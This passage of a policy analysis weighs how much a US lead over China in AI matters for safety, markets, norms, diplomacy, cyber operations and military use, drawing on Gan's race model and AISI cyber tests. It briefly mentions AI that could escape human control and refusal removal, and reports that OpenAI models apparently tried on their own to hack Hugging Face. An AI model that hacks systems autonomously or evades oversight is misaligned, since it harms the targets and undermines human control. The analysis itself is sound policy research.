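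Abiri argues first that AI leads disappear within months. On Chatbot Arena (now Arena), the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Yet the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure as China, and its private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to cheaper training, open publication, researchers changing jobs and Chinese companies adapting to export controls. If a rival has the same capabilities a few months later, a country that deregulated to stay ahead has accepted permanent risks for a temporary advantage. Its rival then has a reason to deregulate too, and both become less safe.

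Abiri also doubts that safety rules slow AI development much. American regulators took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before Congress reformed the process in 1992, and now take about ten. He credits clear procedures, fixed deadlines and adequate funding for the faster reviews. He concedes that bad rules can be expensive, as when the Dodd-Frank Act added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

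Abiri's last argument concerns AI that could escape human control. Nobody can recall or repair such a system after release, so rules adopted after a country wins the race would be too late. He disagrees with those who say democracies must build it first to make sure it is safe, because a model built without strong safeguards will leak or spread to careless and hostile users anyway.

Parts of the evidence are weak. A percentage gap on a ranking doesn't measure how long a lead lasts, although the measured lag in months also suggests that recent leads have been short. The drug example shows that a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one, but a company would release its product even sooner with no review.

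Abiri's argument is strongest against a lead that a country gains by dropping its safety rules. Anthropic mainly wants the United States to gain a lead by cutting off China's access to chips and model outputs, which doesn't require American companies to test less. Abiri allows that a year of superiority could justify a sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits. Even a temporary lead can be enough if it lasts until the dangerous model has been tested.

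The harder problem is getting anyone with a lead to use it to slow down for safety. A company that pauses gives up part of its advantage immediately, while the benefit is uncertain and shared with everyone else. If its leaders believe the next model will bring an even larger advantage, they can always find a reason to put off the pause.

### Rivalry among American companies

An American company that wants to slow down has to consider its American competitors first. Google took the ECI record in March 2025 and again in November, and OpenAI took it back about a month later each time. Chinese labs took about four months to match the first Google model and about six to match the second. If Google had used the whole national lead for safety, it would have been behind OpenAI for most of that time.

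Gan's model shows how such rivalry uses up time that the companies could have spent on safety. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all, but each company also wants the commercial prize for being ahead. A company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies and Gan's values for the rest (0.25%, 0.075 and 0.5), the threshold is about 8.3%. If the companies decided together, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because one of them gets the prize whatever the speed.

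In Gan's main scenario, the three companies race through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that serves them best, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one of them slows to that pace, the chance is still 57%. With two companies instead of three and no rule, it is 53%. Gan set the parameter κ so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed, so the exact numbers mean little. But if the other companies keep racing, a safety pledge by one will reduce the risk much less than the same rule applied to all of them.

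In Gan's model, publishing every discovery immediately would also end the domestic race, since no company could get ahead. But Chinese labs would read the same publications, and the US lead would shrink.

The American government could reply that it can bind its own companies, though not Chinese labs, and so turn a national lead into time that all of those companies could use. The June directive showed how quickly it can act, but so far it has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies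 promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed.

Gan expects audits to help somewhat but not to slow the race. If every company raised the share of its compute that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It wouldn't fall further because the companies would respond to the lower danger by putting more of their compute into research.

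The companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits of joint research and technical standards against the harm to competition. Common safety tests could qualify for this treatment. An agreement to delay better products looks more like a cartel that limits output, which courts usually condemn without weighing its benefits.

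In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

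A law that set the pace would largely avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much of the lead to give up. If they allowed a delay of up to 12 months, the best common rule in Gan's model would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. The 6% result requires a delay of 51 months, more than twice the longest lead that Anthropic hopes for. American companies could not wait that long and stay ahead unless China slowed down too.

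## Lead size and the supply and rules of AI abroad

Anthropic expects a large lead to make Beijing more cooperative, partly because it expects the rest of the world to depend on American AI. It calls capability "a primary driver of market adoption and global distribution". In 2026 American companies had the best models, but developers on one large marketplace used Chinese models far more than American ones.

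### Chinese models on the open market

The marketplace is OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from dozens of companies through a single interface. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 31% of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the last full week of November 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告：智能体吃掉79%的token* (2026) ("OpenRouter's annual report: agents eat up 79% of tokens"), seven of the ten most-used developers of open-weight models are Chinese, and together they account for 83% of open-weight tokens. If that 83% share also held in late November, Chinese models handled nearly two-thirds of all tokens on the platform. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was among the top nine, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

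Closed models, most of them American, still receive nearly three-quarters of customer spending on OpenRouter, despite their much smaller share of tokens. A token from a closed model therefore costs roughly eight to ten times as much, on average, as one from an open-weight model.

Token counts also exaggerate the Chinese share of useful work. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so agents accounted for 79% of tokens in November but only 21% of requests. One cheap model, a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, handled 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Yicai Global also points out that OpenRouter's figures leave out AI companies' own services, the big cloud platforms, chat apps and models that businesses run on their own machines. American models probably get more use than Chinese ones in the first three,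 while the reverse is true of models that businesses run themselves.

The research firm SlashData, working with Mozilla, surveyed 1,494 developers in May 2026. It found that 79% had adopted open models and 71% closed ones, but that open models reached production less often (51% against 63%). At large enterprises, 73% of those who had adopted closed models had put them into production, while the rate for open models hardly varied with company size. If a lack of money or expertise were holding open models back, large companies should have put them into production more often than small ones.

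Legal caution may be part of the explanation. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies write about Chinese models in their papers, but that American patents almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek, though they often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. They suspect that lawyers and compliance departments discourage companies from disclosing Chinese models. If so, patents understate how much American companies use them.

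### Price, data and access

In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, reports that Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. A customer who cared mainly about the skills that Artificial Analysis tests could get the same performance for a quarter of the price, even though K2.5 was six or seven months behind on Epoch's index at its release. In September, Tom's Hardware reported that the best open-weight model was two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of its price.

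These prices are per token, so a model that needs more tokens for a task can lose its price advantage. By December, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost more per task than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. American companies also have the chips to compete on price if they choose to.

Customers consider data privacy as well as price. A hospital or ministry that uses a closed model has to send its data to the developer or a cloud company, but it can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep the data there. This removes one of the main objections to Chinese AI, because a customer can use DeepSeek's model without sending anything to DeepSeek. However, the customer needs chips and skilled staff, which many smaller organisations lack.

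Buyers also want to know whether they will still be able to use a model next year. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two best models for 19 days through no fault of their own. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government that holds a model's weights doesn't depend on the seller's policies or finances. That is true of the version it has downloaded, but it still relies on the seller to release the next one, and Anthropic observes that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models proprietary.

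Customers of Chinese labs have some protection against this, because if one lab stops publishing its weights, another may continue. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier but dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including a phone maker and a food-delivery company.

### How far behind is good enough?

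A cheaper model is good enough when the money it saves is worth more than the extra mistakes it makes. Suppose that an attempt at a task costs c, the model succeeds with probability p, and a failure costs F to find and repair. The expected cost is c + (1 − p)F. The cheaper model B is then the better buy than model A if

F < (c_A − c_B) / (p_A − p_B)

In this example, the best American model completes a task 99% of the time. Each attempt costs $1 with that model and $0.25 with a Chinese one, about the price ratio between GPT-5.2 and K2.5. If American models keep improving as fast as they did on CAISI's scale between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a follower's success rate depends on its lag as follows.

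| Lag of the cheaper model | Its success rate | It is the better buy if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 98% | $53 |
| 6 months | 94% | $16 |
| 12 months | 74% | $3 |
| 24 months | 7% | $0.82 |

The prices are illustrative, but they show why the size of the lead matters to customers. With a three-month lead, the cheaper model is the sensible choice for much office work. At 12 months, it makes sense only if mistakes cost almost nothing, and at 24 months it can hardly do the task. Anthropic is therefore right that a large enough capability gap matters more than price for tasks near the limit of what the best models can do.

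A lead gives little advantage on older and easier tasks. If the follower is 24 months behind but already completes a task 99% of the time, the leader can improve on that by at most one percentage point, and the cheaper model is the better buy unless a failure costs more than $75. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* cites an investor who predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, leaving 5% for OpenAI and Anthropic. The split is a guess, but the amount of routine work grows as models improve. Carey notes in *Mozilla Report* that the price of GPT-4-level performance has fallen 50-fold in three years, from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens.

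Earlier data from OpenRouter suggested that price had little effect on use. BestHub's *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, a second-hand summary, reports that a 10% price cut was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. At that rate, halving a price would increase use by no more than 5%. But the data come from a time when few cheap models could work as agents, and customers switched to cheap models once they could. In January 2026, tokens cost more on average for agents than for human users of OpenRouter ($1.00 against $0.82 per million), but by November they cost much less ($0.12 against $0.41). Part of this fall came from reusing stored input, which costs less. OpenRouter estimates that the move to cheaper open-weight models accounts for 28% of the overall fall in the average price.

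Customers rule out models that can't do the job, then choose among the rest largely on cost and control. A 12-to-24-month lead would therefore let American companies keep the most demanding work, which is also the most profitable. To confine Chinese companies to a small group of autocracies, as in Anthropic's scenario, American companies would also have to sell cheap models for less demanding work.

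### Using AI and inventing it

Jeffrey Ding thinks the contest over the best model gets too much attention. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries have gained economic power mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries, whoever invented them. That takes time because organisations throughout the economy have to change how they work. In ChinAI he gives the example of three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work, and their main job became designing the environment in which agents wrote the code.

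Faster adoption can cancel out a lead. Suppose the leader's economy adopts a technology steadily over ten years, while the follower's starts a year later but needs only eight. The follower catches up in year five and is then ahead until the leader finishes in year ten. If the follower starts two years later instead, the leader stays ahead for the whole ten years. The lead Anthropic hopes for could therefore matter a great deal or very little, depending on whether China really adopts AI faster.

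The "AI+" policy that China's State Council issued in August 2025 aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. According to Luong, Beijing subsidises access to models, and Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half. Luong thinks cheap open models could spread through China's factories and robots, where they would produce data that American companies can't easily obtain and that would improve the next models. Controls on chips would do little to stop this. But data from a Chinese car factory will probably improve industrial robots more than general-purpose models.

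Ding agrees with Luong that adoption is important but disagrees about who is ahead. He points to China's slow adoption of cloud computing, which businesses need for most AI services. If he is right, the United States could lose much of its lead in models and still gain more from AI than China.

The best objection to Ding is that AI may spread faster than electricity did because it can do some of the installation itself. A factory owner in 1900 had to rebuild the factory around electric motors without any help from the motors, whereas a capable agent can rewrite a company's old software and train its staff. One reader of Ding's newsletter complained that Ding had not taken seriously the possibility of massive improvement on a short timeline. Agents' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from a fifth to four-fifths in 11 months, which shows how fast developers can change their habits, but developers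 are the easiest customers to convert.

### Data centres abroad

Anthropic wants the United States to export infrastructure as well as models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the federal government can support the ones it selects with loans and guarantees.

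The largest American-backed project abroad is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, announced in May 2025. OpenAI and its partners intend to use one gigawatt, enough to run about 700,000 H100s, or a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute.

Chinese cloud companies operate in many countries too. In September 2025 Alibaba Cloud had 29 regions, about half of them in mainland China, and announced its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. Amazon's cloud business had 38 regions, most of them outside the United States. A region can contain a few thousand AI chips or several hundred thousand, so these numbers show where the companies can sell rather than how much computing they offer.

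China's exports of AI infrastructure depend mainly on its supply of chips. Huawei makes too few even for China's own labs, so every chip it sends to Malaysia or Brazil is one a customer in China can't use. In the near-parity scenario, China serves its home market with American chips, which frees Huawei's chips for export. Tighter export controls would therefore limit Chinese data centres abroad even if they didn't change the gap between American and Chinese models.

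The controls can also hinder American exports. The rule of 19 November makes most buyers in Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries wait for a licence, and these countries are among the markets where Chinese suppliers would most like to sell.

### Which kinds of dependence last

Models are the easiest part to replace. A developer on OpenRouter can switch by changing a line of code, and customers switch often, so Chinese labs can lose share as quickly as they gain it. Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in 2025 and within a year handled nearly a fifth of the platform's tokens, according to Gul. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 reached the top three in the month of its release.

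Cloud contracts hold customers for longer. A company on a multi-year contract stores its records with one provider and connects them to that provider's databases and security systems, and it has to redo much of this work if it leaves. Chips last for several years and require their own software. Engineers trained in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, write code for it, and the next buyer chooses Nvidia because the code and the engineers are available.

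China shows how persistent this dependence can be. Washington has restricted Nvidia's sales for years and Beijing has promoted Huawei, but DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips after trying Huawei's, and smugglers still find buyers for Nvidia's chips. Chinese developers continued to rely on Nvidia's software and on staff trained to use it after Nvidia's legal sales ended.

Dependence on American technology doesn't last forever if customers fear losing access, and each time Washington exploits that dependence, it gives them a reason to look for alternatives. Jin and colleagues describe how Huawei, cut off from parts of Google's Android system, developed OpenHarmony, an open operating system on which other companies could build. They also found that Chinese developers copied open-source AI projects more often around the time of new American restrictions, while the increase among American developers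 was much smaller.

Infrastructure and models don't have to come from the same country. ChinAI notes that the American search company Perplexity has offered its customers the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A data centre in Jakarta with Nvidia chips can run DeepSeek as easily as an American model, so an American export programme can secure the market for chips without securing the market for models. Chinese data centres abroad are less likely to run American models, because American companies don't share the weights of their best ones. A Huawei data centre can't offer Claude unless Anthropic agrees. A country that builds on Chinese chips therefore mostly gets Chinese models, or the weaker American ones with open weights.

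American infrastructure could outlast an American lead in models by several years. But Washington would mainly keep influence over chips and cloud services, which it already has with a lead of six months.

### How a lead could shape the rules

Anthropic argues that the political system behind the most advanced AI will shape the norms for AI elsewhere. By norms it means both formal rules and expectations, such as whether a model should refuse to help make a weapon. A lead could affect these norms in several ways, and its size matters much more for some than for others.

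Models spread norms through their default behaviour, and the most widely used models, which may not be the most capable, spread them furthest. DeepSeek's R1 avoids topics that the Chinese government censors, and a company that builds a tutor or a news service on it may pass on that censorship without noticing. Developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, according to Luong. But anyone with the weights can change the defaults, and Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained to answer censored questions. Users can also remove a model's refusals, which weakens safety norms. Anthropic cites an independent test in which Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models did.

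ChinAI quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that exported technology carries political values. The internet did not liberalise China, Russia or Iran, though American officials once expected it to. Yoo and Mueller think Chinese infrastructure is equally unlikely to make democratic governments repressive.

Technical standards often come from whoever publishes something useful. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba adopted it within months. DeepSeek had a similar influence while trailing the leading labs. Luong credits it with popularising large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, among open developers. In both cases rivals could adopt the idea freely, so the inventor gained prestige but little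 control. Jin and colleagues found, in government documents going back years, that Chinese policy deliberately links open AI to standards and compatible interfaces.

The leader gains more direct power by setting conditions on access. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Huawei's equipment from its systems. Washington got this concession because G42 needed American chips and had no good substitute. A longer lead in models would strengthen the same kind of pressure, since customers would lose more by refusing. But the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed foreign customers how suddenly access can end, which makes slightly weaker open-weight models more attractive.

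A lead in models has brought little influence in international bodies. The UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote, adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024. In July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI, although the best Chinese model had been more than a year behind when it came out in May. The European Union had no company at the frontier when it passed the world's most detailed AI law that year, but companies must follow that law to sell AI to the EU's 450 million people. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the EU's code of practice in 2025.

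A 24-month lead would not help the United States write AI rules in forums that it chooses to avoid. At the UN in September 2025, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised international control of AI. China had already proposed a global AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, which appeals to countries that can't afford American models.

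### Safety talks with Beijing

Anthropic says that prospects for productive safety talks "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It gives two reasons: a lead would increase American influence over AI safety in China, and it would provide leverage over Beijing. A third reason is that a government far ahead could offer concessions, such as a delay, without falling behind.

A large lead may make it harder for countries to agree on limits to AI. A country that is far behind may see any limit as a way to keep it there. It may also have little to offer in return, because its models aren't yet dangerous enough to worry the leader. When two countries have similar models, each has reason to fear the other's accidents.

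The few talks so far fit the second view slightly better. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China's best model was then more than a year behind, so the United States had a lead of the size Anthropic wants. The two sides announced no agreement, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions.

The 2026 talks produced more, when the US lead was much smaller. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, and Beijing promised to resist any sanctions. The Korea Times (2026) reported in *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York on 20 September, in talks that Bessent called successful. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. He told Trump that the two countries could continue their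 dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). At the time, China's best model on Epoch's index was six to seven months behind. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, read the agreement as each side acknowledging that the other was serious competition.

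Two rounds of talks can't settle the question, because much else had changed between them. Trump had replaced Biden, both governments wanted a trade deal, and models like Mythos Preview had made the dangers of AI easier to see. A larger American lead might have brought a better agreement in 2026, but it wasn't a precondition for reaching an agreement, and the threat of sanctions didn't prevent one.

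The agreement is modest. Berkowitz pointed out that neither government has explained which incidents would justify an alert. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). The two sides have also not settled on a name for the technology. The White House announced that both would call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the official Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), call it AI.

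Beijing called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). That phrase and Xi's call for human control commit China to very little, but they show that its leaders are willing to discuss the risks publicly while Chinese companies try to catch up.

Washington's reluctance may be the larger obstacle. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he hesitated to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A lead longer than the current six months might reassure a president who thinks this way, or it might give him more to protect. Bessent was more open to joint measures. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before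 release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The meeting took place around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. The rule against renting chips to Chinese companies, which Bessent's department had helped write, took effect on the 19th. Washington was therefore trying to increase its lead and negotiate about safety in the same week.

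Ding thinks that these aims conflict. One idea for verifying a future agreement is to build chips that can report how much computing their owners use and for what kind of training. China might accept such chips from American companies under an agreed arrangement. If controls lead Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips instead, the United States would have to persuade Beijing to build in the reporting. Ding concedes that the controls may still be worthwhile despite this drawback, and Anthropic could reply that China would need less monitoring if it had fewer chips. But the policies that would produce a large lead could also remove one of the better ways to verify a safety agreement.

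## Lead size in cyber operations and military power

Cybersecurity is the easiest to check of the benefits that Anthropic expects from a lead. Government institutes measure how well models can hack, and in 2026 some software developers had months to fix their products using a model that attackers didn't have.

### How far behind Chinese models are at hacking

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reported. The benchmark contains 41 flaws in one part of the Chrome browser. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

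The two results give different impressions of the gap. The difference between 32.2% and 76.2% equals about 330 points on CAISI's scale, or about six months of American progress in general capability at the pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This conversion is rough, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and hacking skills may improve at a different pace from general capability. But a model that is six months behind on average can still fail every time at the last and most dangerous step.

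K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished six and seven times. An attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, seven independent attempts give a 52% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9⁷). But the simulation had no active defenders, and failed attempts on a real network could set off alarms.

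UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so the gap in what ordinary users could get from the models was smaller than the gap in their scores.

CAISI also plotted the hacking ability of each country's best models since early 2025. Both lines rise, and the Chinese line stays below the American one. K3's position has a wider margin of error than the others because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

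The best source for the lag in months is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which matches each open-weight model with an earlier American model of similar ability. The last row of the table comes from AISI's follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026).

| Chinese model | American model it matches | Type of test | Lag |
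|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Apr 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Jun 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (Feb 2026) | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Jun 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Oct 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (Jun 2026) | new simulated networks | about 4.5 months |

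AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Axios reported that in May 2026 Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

The December result is surprising because no Chinese model is known to have matched even Mythos Preview in general capability. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, either model could be somewhat better than the other. AISI didn't test turning flaws into working attacks, the skill at which K3 had been weakest. Neither model could break into the hardest network, which had no known weaknesses, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did so in every completed run.

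Moonshot had tried to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training but kept general coding skills, aiming not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Matching a four-month-old American model is consistent with that aim, but it also suggests that a model good enough at coding and long tasks can learn to attack networks without much special training.

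AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how many hours a human expert would need. In February 2026 it found that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and later models improved even faster. At the February rate, if the leader can handle a 20-hour task, a follower 4.7 months behind can handle a ten-hour task, one 12 months behind a task of about three and a half hours, and one 24 months behind a task of about 35 minutes.

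### Repairing software before attackers catch up

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Firefox is the best-documented case. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that its developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found roughly three quarters of the 423. Over 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla had already built a system that directed models where to look, checked their findings and removed duplicates.

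The better model still made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 bugs in an earlier version of Firefox, while Mythos Preview found 271 that Mozilla fixed in a single release. Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, argues in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* that such defects are "finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

Most software projects have fewer staff than Mozilla. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed only 75, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). For flaws of every severity, Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures of 1,596 reported and 97 fixed. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

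Anthropic explained that many of the reports were recent, that it had probably missed some fixes, and that maintainers were overloaded. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found the low number of fixes odd and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Some secrecy is unavoidable because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how much the programme has improved security.

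A fix protects only the people who install it. It can endanger the others, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a fix to protect users who update slowly.

A simple formula shows how the value of a lead depends on installation. Suppose that developers need r months to find and fix a flaw, and that half of the remaining users install the fix every h months. If attackers get a similar model L months after the defenders, the share of users still exposed is

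E = 2^(−(L − r)/h)

The table assumes that r is three months, about the industry's usual 90-day limit for keeping a reported flaw secret. The installation speeds are illustrative: h is two weeks for browsers, three months for company servers, and a year for equipment in hospitals and factories.

| Lead | Browsers still exposed | Company servers still exposed | Hospital and factory equipment still exposed |
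|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 13% | 71% | 92% |
| 6 months | 2% | 50% | 84% |
| 12 months | under 1% | 13% | 59% |
| 24 months | under 1% | under 1% | 30% |

A longer lead adds almost no protection for browsers, which update themselves, and isn't enough to protect equipment that hospitals and factories rarely update. It helps most with systems that are updated at speeds between these two. Companies can also protect themselves by installing fixes faster. With a six-month lead, doubling their speed cuts the share of exposed servers from 50% to 25%. At their old speed, they would need three more months of lead to get the same result.

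Fixing software flaws also makes spying harder for the leading country. Repairs to Firefox or open-source software protect Chinese users as well as American ones, so American intelligence agencies can no longer use the flaws. Washington could keep some flaws secret for its own hackers, but Chinese hackers with a similar model might find the same ones a few months later.

### When attackers get a similar model

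Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Attackers had a partial match by June, when researchers found that GLM-5.2 was as good as Mythos at finding bugs in some situations, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). Defenders can repair a flaw once they find it, but attackers must also work out how to exploit it, so models that are better at finding flaws than at exploiting them tend to favour defence.

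By the time a follower matches the leader's current model, defenders may have a newer one. Mythos Preview found hundreds of bugs in Firefox that earlier models had missed, so an attacker whose model is one generation behind would probably find mostly flaws that Mozilla has already fixed. Even a lead of a few months can protect well-maintained software if defenders scan it with each new model and users install the fixes. Unmaintained software gets no such protection, and developers keep adding code with new flaws.

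Attackers can also use the leader's models. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to run an espionage campaign almost entirely by itself. A larger American lead would make access to American models more valuable to attackers, so American companies would have to monitor their users as carefully as the US government monitors chip exports.

Open-weight models help defenders too. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used them in July to fend off OpenAI models that were trying to hack into it on their own. Beijing has begun to worry about the same technology spreading, and in October it proposed banning exports of AI systems that generate malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities, ChinaTechNews reported.

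### How quickly armed forces adopt AI

Anthropic claims that a government with a new capability in targeting, hacking or drone swarms can field it "in weeks, not years". This is most plausible for hacking, because a military hacker can download an open-weight model on the day it appears and try it on a target without waiting for new equipment. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), published by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services to the US government, reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devoted an annex of its November report to the AI lab Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.

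Software for planning and intelligence can spread almost as fast. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set the Pentagon a target of making new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. The following month, after a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Claude but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. If the Pentagon needs months to replace one chatbot with another, it will probably need longer to build a new model into a weapon.

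Weapons have taken longer. Project Maven, which used AI to recognise objects in drone video, started in April 2017 and reached troops that December, which the Pentagon considered fast. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous drones within two years through its Replicator programme, but it had delivered only hundreds by then. American policy also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Armies at war move faster. Ukrainian drone units have updated their software within weeks, but they already had the drones, the operators and constant feedback from the front.

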